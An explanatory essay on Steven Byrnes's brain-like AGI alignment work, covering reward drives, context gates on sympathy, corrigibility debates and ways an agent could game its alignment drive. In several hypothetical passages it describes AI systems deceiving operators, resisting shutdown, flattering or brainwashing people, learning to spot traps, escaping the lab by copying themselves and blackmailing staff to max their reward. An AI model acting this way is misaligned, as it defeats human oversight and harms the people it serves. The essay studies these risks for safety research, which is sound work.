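The pessimist then accuses the optimist of inconsistency. Respect for norms was supposed to be safe because it isn't about outcomes, yet now it has to cover outcomes decades away. The optimist replies that Approval Reward always produced a mixture of desires. An agent might care about the story of its life as a whole, and take pride both in cooperating today and in helping people reach a good future. The pessimist answers that these two desires will still conflict, and that nothing guarantees that concern about distant effects will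 be strong enough to change what the agent does now. The optimist agrees, and claims only that the plan might work.

The optimist's answer also needs a way to decide which norms count. An agent that judged every plan by today's norms would resist changes that people might have good reasons to make, such as treating animals better. If its standard changed with public opinion, it would have to work out how much it had caused that opinion to change. That would be hard for an agent that advises millions of people, and its other desires would give it a reason to underestimate its influence.

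The optimist also points out that people have the same mixture of desires, and that normal people don't force others into experience machines. The pessimist suspects that humanity may be heading that way over the long term. Byrnes has no evidence that settles this. He concludes that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, partly because of the argument from the two limits, but that the failure could happen in practice if designers get the balance wrong.

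### Does good conduct depend on fear of exposure?

The agent might also follow norms only while somebody could catch it breaking them. Approval Reward makes people want admiration, and some writers explain much of human behaviour as the pursuit of status. A superintelligence that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could feel more adoration than any human can now.

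Honesty could also fail if an agent stops expecting its lies to be discovered. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines somebody finding out and feels ashamed. He imagines this only because exposure seems possible. A much more capable agent could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, and the idea of exposure might then seem incoherent to it. On the pessimist's view, Approval Reward makes people of roughly equal power cooperate because they can catch and shame one another, so it can't make a superintelligence treat people well.

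The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces pride, which doesn't need a real audience. People care about how they would look to Jesus or to a favourite cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the character into liking them. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes guesses that a typical person imagines how others see them perhaps 10,000 times a day and gets a little Approval Reward each time, a feeling he thinks we sometimes call pride. The reward comes immediately, even if nobody ever learns what the person did.

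Byrnes also reconsiders his own honesty. He worries about lying even to people who wouldn't much mind, but contradicting someone in public hardly bothers him when he is confident he is right, even though he knows it will annoy them. This suggests to him that he mainly fears failing to be honest and correct, qualities he takes pride in. Whether an AGI has this fear or merely fears exposure could be decisive, because a ruthless AGI that merely feared exposure would wait until it had a really good plan.

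He tests the idea with a thought experiment in which Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV, and he presses it. The offers get worse each day. By the tenth, the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse, and he refuses, even though nobody would ever know if he pressed it.

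Byrnes compares himself with an AGI in a laboratory whose reward function responds only to outward behaviour. The AGI gets away with breaking small rules, then larger ones, and eventually copies itself onto the internet and starts gathering power. Byrnes's choices don't escalate like this because the thought of the harm alone brings negative reward, as with the spider that is out of sight. This argument shows how conduct could stay good with no chance of being caught, but the evidence for it is Byrnes's prediction of what he would do.

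The pessimist doubts that pride can last without real experiences of approval and shame, because people's judgment and behavior deteriorate when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. But as Byrnes says, Lee's power was far from absolute, and he still lived among people who could judge him. The optimist also hopes that if human pride needs occasional contact with reality, designers could find the setting that causes this and change it in an AGI. The pessimist thinks there are deep reasons for the need.

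Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way. He distinguishes two ways Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" way, Bob admires people who love wine and takes it up to impress them. In the "desire-first" way, Bob already loves wine, comes to admire other people who love it, and then takes pride in being like them.

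Byrnes doubts that the person-first approach would make an AGI honest. Designers could choose whose approval the AGI seeks, such as that of a man called Hugh, but they would have little control over how it gets that approval. Hugh will sometimes approve of honest work and sometimes of work that only looks honest. Since his approval is all these occasions have in common, the AGI would probably learn to want the approval itself, and would lie or cheat to get it.

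He therefore prefers the desire-first way, which he thinks is how his own delight in understanding things made him scrupulous about honesty. He still wants some real approval from real people, because the agent is supposed to share what it learns with them.

Byrnes admits that this looks convoluted, and his pessimist finds it terrifying to rely on it when differences in power are unprecedented. Replying to a reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he said he had strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI, but no proof that it can't.

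### Yudkowsky's and Soares's case for instability

Yudkowsky and Soares think that corrigibility is unstable in a capable agent with long-term goals. Yudkowsky once suggested picturing a paperclip maximiser as "a kind of malfunctioning time machine" that produces whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. Such a system values intermediate events only for their effect on the final number of paperclips. Letting people switch it off would usually reduce that number, so it has a reason to stop them.

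Telling the agent to want whatever its overseer wants doesn't solve this, as Yudkowsky argues in an essay on the "problem of fully updated deference". The agent's goal would still be about how the world ends up. In Byrnes's summary, the agent might resist shutdown, kill the overseer and take apart the overseer's brain to learn exactly which future the overseer preferred, and then create that future.

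Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that training can make a young AI shy away from thoughts about deception, but that this can stop working as the AI gets better at thinking. Deceiving its operators would help the AI reach its objectives, he says, and general intelligence is largely the ability to notice and use such facts. The AI will also learn general techniques, such as restating a hard problem in abstract terms and solving that version. If it represents its operators as points in a network with different chances of causing a delay, it can find a way around them without having any thought it was trained to avoid.

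Designers can't easily train this away, because an AI that couldn't restate problems or combine ideas in new ways wouldn't be much use. Soares therefore considers good behaviour in early tests weak evidence. He compares this to how people who would refuse to stab a hundred civilians might still drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands. He thinks it's possible to solve the problem, either by arranging things so that deception wouldn't actually help the AI or by making sure it never combines the thoughts that lead to deception. He thinks the second option requires a much deeper understanding of the AI's mind than simply penalising deception does.

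Byrnes answers, as his optimist does about norms, that the critics assume the agent's good motives are "stupid and myopic". In Soares's story, the aversion to deception works like a reflex, while all of the AI's intelligence goes into the task. If the AI strongly wanted to be honest, and wanted to keep that desire, it would use its intelligence for honesty too. It would look for ways its plans might mislead people, however abstractly it had stated the problem, and would be glad to find them in time.

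The answer is convincing for an agent that already has such a desire, but it is less clear that training would produce the desire rather than only the reflex. Deception is harder to specify than "more paperclips" because it takes countless forms with unclear boundaries, and the reward function will miss many of them. Byrnes admits that he has "no great plan for controlling AGI motivations at all".

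Byrnes reads Yudkowsky and Soares as expecting powerful AIs to care only about the distant future, and he thinks they overlooked an agent that has other desires too and is only slightly less powerful. Commenters on his essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* questioned this reading. One pointed out that formal work on corrigibility, including the 2015 paper that Soares co-wrote, scores whole sequences of actions and observations instead of final states. The commenter who wrote the longest critique argued that researchers at Soares's institute probably tried something close to Byrnes's idea and found that it didn't work. This commenter wanted Byrnes to write "the humans remain in control" as a mathematical function in a toy world, and asked whether an agent that weighted this heavily enough to be safe would still be useful.

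Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to express such fuzzy concepts mathematically, although human brains clearly use them. He said he was only rebutting the claim that this line of research is doomed, and he had become somewhat more skeptical of the research over the previous two years.

It is reasonable to ask for a mathematical treatment of corrigibility, since *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines one version, called shutdown instructability. The paper proves that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. But a brain-like AGI would still have to learn a desire that met this definition.

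Max Harms, an alignment researcher, thinks treating corrigibility as a constraint on other goals is a problem because those goals give the AI reasons to resist shutdown. He would make corrigibility the only goal, which is difficult in a brain-like AGI because it also needs curiosity. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with strange, inhuman drives might turn down chances to take power. It compares such an AI to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. It still calls relying on AIs smarter than people to turn down power extremely dangerous.

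## What happens when context decides how much the drive counts?

With fixed weights, an agent trades its drives against one another at the same rate all day. Animals don't live like this, because a meal matters far more to a starving animal than to a full one. Say a meal triggers a signal of 5, exploring triggers a signal of 2, and exploring has a weight of 1. If food also has a weight of 1, the animal keeps eating after it is full. If food has a weight of 0.1, the animal goes exploring while it starves. No single weight suits both states. Brains get round this by context gating, which scales a drive up or down, or switches it off, according to the situation and the state of the body:

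r = g₁(c)w₁r₁ + g₂(c)w₂r₂ + …

Here c is the context and each g is a gate, a number that depends on c. A gate of 1 leaves the drive's weight unchanged, a gate of 0 removes the drive, and a negative gate reverses it. If the gate on food is 1 in a starving animal and 0.1 in a full one, the same weight of 1 works in both states.

A drive's influence at any moment depends only on the product of its gate and its weight, so an alignment drive with a weight of 1,000 has no effect while its gate is 0. Even gates that never close can undo a designer's choices. Suppose the alignment drive has a weight of 4 and a gate that varies between 0.1 and 1, while curiosity has a weight of 1 and a gate that varies between 0.5 and 3. The designer chose a ratio of 4 to 1, but the actual ratio ranges from 8 to 1 in favour of alignment to 7.5 to 1 against it.

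### The gates on sympathy

Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) puts several gates into his proposed compassion/spite circuit. He calls this part of the theory speculative and "oversimplified at best". Put into symbols, the circuit's signal is roughly:

sympathy signal = p × f × a × s

The number s represents how the other person seems to feel, with negative values for suffering. The person gate p is 1 while one is thinking of a person and 0 otherwise. The friend gate f runs from 1 for a friend to −1 for an enemy, and the arousal gate a tracks how important the person seems. In an example with invented numbers, somebody's suffering (s = −5) could have very different effects depending on the gates.

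| Who is suffering | p | f | a | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend who seems important | 1 | 1 | 2 | −10 |
| A friend who seems unimportant | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 |
| An enemy who seems important | 1 | −1 | 2 | +10 |
| Someone not perceived as a person | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Doubling the weight on sympathy would also double the reward for the enemy's suffering, and would have no effect for the person in the last row.

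The person gate starts with simple detectors in the brainstem that respond to things like faces, voices and the way people walk. They switch on what Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). Learned predictors later switch it on when one is only thinking about somebody. For a fraction of a second, the flag turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment probably belongs to the other person, so if Zoe looks stressed, the Steering Subsystem can treat the stress as hers.

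The flag can stay off without ill will. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes mentions somebody who notices a person's deformities instead of their face, or who thinks of the person as an automaton. An AGI planning a city's water supply might think of the residents only as a demand curve, and then the flag might never come on.

Byrnes leaves open how the brain sets the friend gate and imagines that many circuits contribute. One circuit may move a person towards "friend" when thinking of them coincides with something good, such as being given food when hungry, and perhaps towards "enemy" when it coincides with something bad. If an AGI worked this way, a supervisor who kept interrupting its experiments to correct it could slowly become an enemy, without the AGI ever deciding to dislike her. This matters because corrigibility depends most on how the AGI treats the people who correct it.

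Some animal evidence supports a gate of this kind. Byrnes cites a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards the trapped rat. He adds that his circuit isn't needed to explain this, since the rats might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

The arousal gate depends on a brief jump in alertness when one notices someone. Byrnes says he feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but interactions with his boss feel higher-stakes, so he reacts more strongly to how his boss seems to feel. Those stakes are his own, so an AGI that had become powerful enough to need nobody might find very few people important in this sense. If designers had copied this gate faithfully, the AGI's sympathy would shrink as its power grew. They could avoid this by setting the gate to the same high value for everyone,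 but the AGI would then react equally strongly to every passer-by's stubbed toe.

All of this can happen without the agent intending it. People also have a motive to close these gates, because sympathizing with suffering is unpleasant, but that is a separate problem.

### Scaling every drive or only one

Byrnes wonders whether arousal scales only the compassion/spite circuit or makes all good things seem better and all bad things worse. This matters for an alignment drive because scaling one circuit alone would change its weight relative to other drives.

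Suppose an agent can get 6 units of reward from its research or 5 from helping someone. If arousal doubles every drive, the totals are 12 and 10, and the agent still chooses research. If it doubles only the drive to help, the totals are 6 and 10, and the agent helps. So a signal that scales every drive equally can't make up for an alignment drive that is too weak, because it doesn't change which option the agent prefers.

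This holds only while the general signal stays constant. If the research would happen on a quiet afternoon with a signal of 1, and the helping in a crisis with a signal of 2, the totals are 6 for research and 10 for helping. The signal then gives more weight to whatever happens in exciting moments, whichever drive is responsible. An agent with a strong curiosity drive could be drawn to crises because they are interesting.

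Byrnes also thinks that very high arousal can feel bad by itself, as when somebody is overwhelmed. He suggests this is because the brain assumes the worst in a high-stakes situation unless it has evidence that things are going well. Arousal therefore adds its own term to the sum as well as acting as a multiplier. If being present at a crisis adds −8 whatever the agent does there, and helping adds +5, the agent does best to leave.

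The brain sends its general signals largely through neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond. Byrnes thinks the main controller of arousal is the locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in humans whose activity can rise and fall within half a second. It releases noradrenaline over much of the brain, as one would expect of a signal that scales many drives together, although he grants that treating arousal as one number is probably too simple. Other chemical signals are more local. The neurons that produce hunger in mice have mostly separate branches to more than a dozen places, and one of these branches affects how a mouse treats infants.

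### Hungry mice and other animals' pups

Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, studied virgin female laboratory mice, which normally either ignore unfamiliar pups or look after them. The researchers filmed each mouse for 15 minutes with two newborn pups in its home cage, before and after depriving it of food, usually for six hours.

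About 60 percent of the hungry mice attacked the pups. The proportion rose with time without food, levelled off after three hours, and fell when the mice could eat again. Mice that had looked after pups in the earlier test, when they were fed, attacked as quickly as mice that had ignored them. Hunger didn't make the mice more aggressive in general, since they were no more likely to attack prey or adult intruders.

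The attackers were no hungrier than the others, judging by how much they ate and by a hunger hormone in their blood. Part of the difference came from the reproductive cycle. Hunger made 70 percent of 40 mice in metoestrus, a stage after ovulation, attack pups, but only 32 percent of 19 mice in oestrus, the fertile stage. The proportion that attacked followed the ratio of the hormones progesterone and oestradiol. This ratio only weakly predicted what an individual mouse would do, with an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) of about 0.07.

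Cao and colleagues then tested the hormones' role by removing their receptors from the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus involved in parental care. Without the oestradiol receptor, every hungry mouse attacked, compared with a predicted 40 percent. Without the progesterone receptor, 23 percent attacked, compared with a predicted 53 percent. Neither change made well-fed mice attack, so altering the hormone signal was not enough by itself.

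Both states act on a type of ion channel that keeps preoptic neurons active. Hormones affect how many of these channels the neurons have, and hunger releases a chemical, neuropeptide Y, that inhibits the channels. During a fast, neurons with many channels stay active, but neurons with few fall silent, and the mouse tends to attack pups. The hunger neurons reach this area through a separate branch from the ones that control eating. When the researchers stimulated this branch for 30 minutes, all five well-fed mice attacked pups. Stimulating a branch to another part of the hypothalamus made mice eat more but did not change their social behaviour.

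The gated sum describes this only roughly. The hungry mice attacked the pups rather than just neglecting them, so hunger must have released or strengthened something that favours attack, as well as switching off care. The result looks more like Byrnes's friend gate changing sign than like a weight falling to zero. The change also happened within hours in mice that had never met pups before the experiment, so new learning about pups can't explain it. Hunger altered the animals' reactions directly, whereas a gate on reward would work more slowly, by changing what an agent learns.

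Once the aggression began, it seemed to sustain itself. Activity in the preoptic neurons fell further with each attack, and the size of the fall predicted how soon the next attack came. The recordings of attacks came from only five mice, but a designer would want to know whether a gate that closes for a temporary reason will reopen when that reason is gone.

Cao and colleagues cite another study in which repeated contact with pups seems to have prevented the hungry mice from attacking them, though nobody knows how. A review, *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, adds that the competition also works in the other direction, as the presence of pups can suppress eating in hungry mice. Designers could copy this by having the alignment drive reduce curiosity whenever a person is in trouble.

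Hormones also change care over longer periods. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (Logeman, Horvath and colleagues, 2025) reports a group of neurons in mice that is active only in nursing mothers. Stimulating these neurons makes virgin females more caring. In a different group of neurons, male sex hormones promote aggression towards pups. So the same social drive can vary in strength within one species.

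Mice presumably evolved these gates because they were useful. In the Francis Crick Institute's *Hunger influences the behaviour of female mice towards pups*, Cao points out that looking after pups usually takes a lot of energy. An AGI would have no need to turn against people when its battery ran low. But a programmer might reasonably have a robot's charging drive go up at low battery and its other drives, including concern for people, go down, so that the robot survives.

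### Seminarians in a hurry

Being late can have a similar effect on people. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, staged an emergency for 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk, either on the jobs that suit seminary graduates or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a beaten stranger whom a priest has passed by. An assistant then sent the students to another building to record their talks, telling some that they were late, some that they should go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway who coughed twice and groaned.

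Five of the 8 students with time to spare (63 percent) offered some form of help, as did 10 of the 22 in the middle group (45 percent) and 1 of the 10 who were late (10 percent). The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because the groups were so small.

The subject of the talk made less difference. Of those about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53 percent helped, compared with 29 percent of the rest, and Darley and Batson could not rule out chance. A real effect of that size could easily be missed with 40 people, so the experiment is weak evidence that thinking about kindness doesn't make people kinder. Thinking about kindness does not guarantee that someone will help, though, since several students on their way to give the Good Samaritan talk stepped over the man.

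Darley and Batson offer two explanations for the hurried students' behaviour. Almost all of the students recalled afterwards that the man might have needed help, but some apparently did not realise this as they passed him, and so did not see that they had a moral decision to make. Others arrived looking anxious, as though they had noticed the man and decided to go on. They were late for somebody who was relying on them, so Darley and Batson think they were torn between two people rather than callous.

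In terms of the gated sum, some of the students had a shut person gate, and others had an open one but gave more weight to a competing drive. Raising the weight on sympathy might have changed what the anxious students did, but it would not have affected those who didn't register a person in distress, because a shut gate multiplies that weight by zero.

The students' type of religious belief also failed to predict who would stop. Among the 16 who helped, though, the more orthodox tended to insist on helping after the man had said he was all right. Darley and Batson suggest that people decide instantly whether to help, depending on the situation, but that personality has time to affect how they help. Sixteen people are too few to establish this. If it is right, a designer who sets the weights well may determine how an agent helps but not when it does.

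### A gate that is open 99 percent of the time

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions that affect people. In 9,900 of them, 1 unit of harm is at stake each time and the gate on the agent's alignment drive is open. The other 100 are emergencies with 1,000 units at stake in each, and the gate is shut because the agent is rushed or under threat. The gate is open for 99 percent of the decisions, but the drive is active for only 9,900 of the 109,900 units at stake, or 9 percent.

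Testing could easily miss this. If developers checked 50 of these decisions at random, there would be a 60 percent chance that none was an emergency. The link between emergencies and shut gates is plausible, since hurry, danger and conflict with other people often occur together. Developers would do better to check the gate in the most serious situations they can think of, though the worst emergencies are also the hardest to stage convincingly.

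A shut gate also affects what the agent learns. Suppose ordinary days have taught it that harming someone has a value of −1. In its first emergency it may hold back out of habit, but if it does harm somebody, the penalty is multiplied by 0. If it can tell emergencies from ordinary days, it will learn that harm carries no penalty in emergencies. By the tenth-of-the-gap rule, it loses nine-tenths of its reluctance after 22 such experiences. If the weight on the drive were ten times as high, the value would start at −10, and 22 such experiences would bring it to −1, where the first agent started.

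Designers could try to prevent this by pausing the alignment drive's learning whenever its gate is shut, so that the agent keeps its old reluctance. Byrnes thinks the brain does something like this in other cases, by letting certain predictors learn only while one is paying attention to the relevant input. But the agent would need a separate prediction for each drive, because otherwise pausing learning for one would pause it for all of them. It would also learn nothing new about how to treat people in emergencies, so it would have to rely on what it had learned at other times.

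Byrnes uses the same idea to explain why some people seem much more driven by Sympathy Reward than by Approval Reward, or the reverse, even though he traces both to one circuit. His imaginary Phoebe barely reacts when she sees someone out of the corner of her eye or overhears a distant conversation, but she reacts strongly to eye contact. Her circuit gives reward mostly when somebody is thinking about her, so she grows up caring more about being liked than about how other people are doing. Two agents with identical drive weights could differ in the same way if their gates opened at different moments.

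### Fixing the friend gate

The simplest proposed repair is to keep the friend gate positive, so that nobody can become an enemy. In the table above, the enemy's suffering would then produce −10 instead of +10. Byrnes doesn't think this would make an AGI too soft on bullies. An agent that felt sympathy for the victims and could think ahead would have enough reason to stop a bully without wanting the bully to suffer.

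Byrnes's reservation is that an agent without spite might misread spiteful people, because the circuit's predictors learn to recognise other people's feelings from the agent's own. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he leans towards a workaround in which the agent watches many people until it forms its own concepts of their emotions, and programmers then find and label those concepts. This would require better tools for reading a learned model, and he says a full account of human emotions doesn't exist yet.

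A commenter on that essay doubted that the friendly and hostile halves of the circuit can be separated. The commenter argued that whatever produces allies in a capable learning system tends to produce adversaries too, and that attempts to keep only one half will meet more resistance as the system becomes more capable. The commenter gave no evidence for this, and a programmer can hold an innate gate constant in code. The objection is stronger if it concerns learned desires, because an agent whose friend gate never moves can still learn that certain people get in its way.

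Fixing the friend gate doesn't change the other gates. An agent that can't hate anyone can still fail to notice people or find them unimportant. The late seminarians and the AGI with the demand curve both went wrong without treating anyone as an enemy.

### Counting too few beings or too many

To control the person gate, designers need a way to detect people. Byrnes thinks detection is relatively easy, since ordinary machine learning can recognise faces and voices. Deciding what should count as a person is harder. If the detectors miss some people, the agent may be as indifferent to them as most of us are to bacteria. Detectors that are too broad may lead the agent to sympathise with teddy bears. Byrnes's real-life example of this second error is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA.

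Even a detector that missed only one person in a thousand would miss about 8 million of the 8 billion people alive. A detector of faces and voices will do worst with people who are out of sight or silent, including those who appear in the agent's plans only as statistics. The learned predictors are supposed to extend the flag to these people, so whether the agent flags most of humanity would depend on how well it generalises from the few people it has met.

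The human boundary isn't fixed either. Byrnes describes people who see bees as automatons but begin to care about them after reading a blog post or finding that their friends do. He also speculates that until sometime between 1300 and 800 BC, realistic statues in the Near East seemed alive to adults, which would explain why people fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols. If culture can move the human boundary this far, an AGI's boundary could also move, in either direction.

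Byrnes would tune an AGI's detectors to people and not to animals. He expects animals to do well anyway, because most people want them treated well when this requires no sacrifice. His expectation depends heavily on that condition, since treating animals well often requires sacrifice.

The commenter who doubted that the circuit's friendly and hostile halves can be separated also worried about an agent that recognises everyone as a person but feels little sympathy for people who are far away or hold different views. Such an agent might put one country's security ahead of everyone else's welfare. It would pass any test of whether it recognises people, because the fault is that it responds too weakly to some of them. In the formula above, the person gate would be open for those people and the arousal gate nearly shut.

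### Letting a module set the gates

In LeCun's proposed architecture, a part of the agent called the configurator could make different drives stronger for different tasks. This amounts to a gated sum in which the configurator computes the gates.

Adjusting each drive's weight to the context could be very useful, because a robot carrying a full pan of hot oil should be less curious than one on an empty beach, and a programmer couldn't list every such case in advance. Its safety depends on what determines the configurator's settings. Meta AI explains that LeCun assumes every module is differentiable, which lets training signals pass back through it. If designers trained the configurator on success at tasks, it would tend to give concern for people less weight wherever that concern slowed the agent down. LeCun's hardwiring would protect the content of each drive but not its weight.

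A simple safeguard is to limit how far the gates can move. Suppose the alignment drive has a weight of 4 and curiosity a weight of 1, as before, but the code keeps the gate on alignment at 0.5 or above and the gate on curiosity at 2 or below. The ratio of alignment to curiosity then can't fall below 1 to 1, whatever the configurator does. The limits would have to cover every drive that could compete with alignment. An alignment drive that never switches off will also sometimes distract the agent from a task that needs its full attention, such as surgery. And the limits can't help if the alignment drive's signal is zero because the detectors have missed the person.

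## Can the agent game or disable its own alignment drive?

Designers can keep the gate on an alignment drive from closing, but the agent still decides what to look at and think about. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant to think about, so it rewards the agent both for helping the friend and for no longer thinking about her.

Suppose the thought of a suffering friend brings a reward of −1 per step, and helping her takes 20 steps and 5 units of lost curiosity reward. Once she feels better, the agent enjoys thinking about her and collects P units of pleasure in total. If s is the weight on Sympathy Reward, helping scores:

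s(P − 20) − 5

Looking away scores 0. If the friend recovers completely and P is 30, the agent helps whenever the weight s is above 0.5. If she has a chronic illness that the agent can only ease, P might be 10, and helping scores −10s − 5. This is negative for every positive weight and falls as the weight rises, so the agent looks away. A strong Sympathy Reward could therefore lead the agent to help a friend with a broken leg but avoid one with a chronic illness.

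### Ways of not noticing

Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that people can avoid sympathy through motivated reasoning as well as by looking away. In motivated reasoning, a person's wishes steer what they notice and conclude, and this can affect each of the gates. Someone who would feel better not caring may come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person, or may find an excuse to believe that the sufferer is doing fine. Byrnes thinks all of this happens, and that the real puzzle is why anyone ever does pay attention to a suffering friend.

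He has several partial answers. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to see yourself as compassionate. Anxiety brings a person's attention back to a problem even when they would rather think about something else. Love, and a separate drive to think about people and spend time with them, may also keep the friend in mind.

An AGI would have these protections only if programmers supplied them. Byrnes's plan in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* includes the reward for attending to people but leaves out love, because he thinks love works on much the same engineering principles as Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. If love is part of what stops people from looking away, leaving it out might weaken the alignment drive. A designer might also, understandably, leave out anxiety and lose another protection.

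Approval Reward has a weakness of its own. Byrnes discusses the "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics", a blogger's joking name for our habit of blaming people who touch a problem without completely solving it, even if they made things better, but not people who did nothing. Byrnes suggests that we learn from childhood to value friends who can't bear to see us suffer, and that we can judge this only by watching people deal with someone in trouble. We learn nothing about Alice from her inaction if she is abroad and doesn't know that Bob is suffering, but she seems callous if she meets him, helps a little and leaves.

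An agent that wants approval but can help only a little therefore risks blame if it gets involved with the problem. It avoids that risk if it never learns about the problem, so in this case Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward both favour ignorance.

### When people can choose not to know

In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, players chose between two payments. One gave the player $6 and an anonymous partner $1, and the other gave each of them $5. Most players who saw all the amounts chose the equal split. Other players saw only their own payments. They knew that the partner's payments were equally likely to be as before or swapped, in which case taking $6 would be better for both. They could press a button to find out for free, but many didn't, and the equal split became much less common.

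A player who cares enough about the partner to give up a dollar should also care enough to press a button. The result fits Byrnes's account, but it doesn't isolate Sympathy Reward, because a player who never looks can also go on thinking of himself as fair, which has more to do with Approval Reward. The partner was a stranger, and the stakes were small.

In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), Daryl Cameron and colleagues tested more directly whether people avoid empathy. Volunteers repeatedly chose between two decks of photographs of people. With one deck, they had to feel what the person was feeling, and with the other, they had to describe the person from the outside. They didn't have to give money or help with either deck, yet they tended to avoid the empathy deck and found empathy more tiring. They avoided it even when the people were smiling.

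Displeasure at suffering can't explain that last result, because Sympathy Reward would make a happy face pleasant. Effort seems to matter too, and the avoidance disappeared when the researchers led people to believe they were good at empathy. An AGI might have a similar problem if modelling someone's feelings took up thinking time that its other drives could use.

### Flattery and manipulation

Even an agent that pays attention to people may satisfy the drive without doing them any good. Suppose a manager asks an agent whether her plan will work, and it won't. She approves of frank criticism 30 percent of the time and of gentle praise 80 percent of the time. If her approval has weight a, the average reward is 0.3a for honesty and 0.8a for flattery, so flattery is rewarded more at any positive weight.

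Judging the agent by her approval a year later seems to fix this only if the agent is too weak to manipulate her. By then the plan has failed, and she might approve of the honest answer 90 percent of the time and the flattering one only 10 percent. But a more capable agent could control what she learns about the failure and how she feels about it, and if that earns her approval every time, it beats honesty. A test on weak agents would make the reward look sound because they can't do this.

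Byrnes expects the same pattern, in which an agent that seeks present approval would flatter people and one that seeks eventual approval would brainwash them. He thinks an agent that takes pride in being helpful, as most people understand the word, would still flatter, because few people find it kind when somebody keeps pressing a disagreement. This is partly why he prefers an agent that enjoys finding and sharing the truth, even when this makes it disagreeable.

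His optimist objects that a flatterer can do useful work if people can check the results. The pessimist doubts that any checkable task would protect the world from a dangerous superintelligence. The optimist then suggests having AIs debate each other in front of a judge, since agents that flatter without being ruthless might not try to subvert the debate. But the debate would still fail if the agents mainly want the judge to feel understood, because they wouldn't be trying to win the argument.

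A commenter proposed making the agent averse to risk, so that it would accept a small, certain payment over a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied with a toy case in which flattering advice earns the AI $500 today, but the advice doesn't work and a rogue AI soon destroys everyone. Honest advice might prevent this, but only if people believe it. An AI that wants the certain $500 enough to give up on rebellion also has a reason to prefer flattery to honesty. The commenter disputed the odds in this example and thought people could make honest work nearly certain to pay off.

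A reward function might look for signs of distress and happiness, but an agent can produce those signs by force or by altering people. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes challenges readers to write down any reward function meant to support human well-being, and offers to explain how an agent could game it.

### Outsiders who fake distress

Other people can exploit the drive too, by acting miserable to get what they want from the agent. Byrnes notes that people can also exploit Approval Reward, by withholding approval until they get what they want. He adds that the incentive affects what people really feel as well as what they pretend to feel. An agent that always rushed to the most upset person in the room might therefore teach people to be upset more often.

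Making the agent more sceptical would help defend against faked distress, but could also make it turn away people who need help. Suppose 1,000 people in real distress and 50 fakers ask for help, and the agent's test for fakery catches 90 percent of the fakers but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the others. It would turn away 45 fakers and 50 people in real distress, so more than half of the people it rejected would need help.

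Scepticism also gives the agent an easy way to stop feeling sympathy. Motivated reasoning can lead it to conclude "she's only acting", because that would mean the sufferer is really all right. An agent with a strong Sympathy Reward would be the easiest to exploit if it were trusting, but it would also have the most to gain from becoming too suspicious.

### Rewards that see only behaviour

Byrnes attributes much of this gaming to the reward function's inputs. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025), he calls reward functions "behaviorist" if they depend only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Examples include a game score and a reward model trained on human ratings of a chatbot's answers. He thinks almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist, and that any such function would eventually lead a brain-like AGI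 to pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to do serious harm.

Byrnes argues that an agent can learn to follow rules only by sometimes breaking them, and nobody will catch every breach. The reward function therefore supports "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" consistently but "follow the rules" only inconsistently, so the agent ends up with the first motive. That motive is more complicated than simply following the rules, but Byrnes points out that game-playing programs already learn to avoid the ghosts in *Pac-Man* except when they turn blue, and an exception for unobserved rule-breaking is no harder to learn.

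Developers could set traps, giving the agent apparent chances to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes thinks traps are useful as a check but won't change what the agent wants. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been caught trying to escape and punished several times, but would still leave if the guards were gone and a bus was waiting outside. He also compares it to someone who likes good scones and buys a bad one. The buyer still likes good scones but learns to judge them more carefully, and a trapped agent likewise learns to recognise traps.

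He expects the agent to prefer getting a copy of itself out of the laboratory over any other opportunity, because the copy could help with nearly any goal. It could buy computing power, hire people to improve the agent's work, or blackmail staff into setting the reward to its maximum. The blackmail would perfectly satisfy an alignment drive based only on behaviour, even though people would fare badly.

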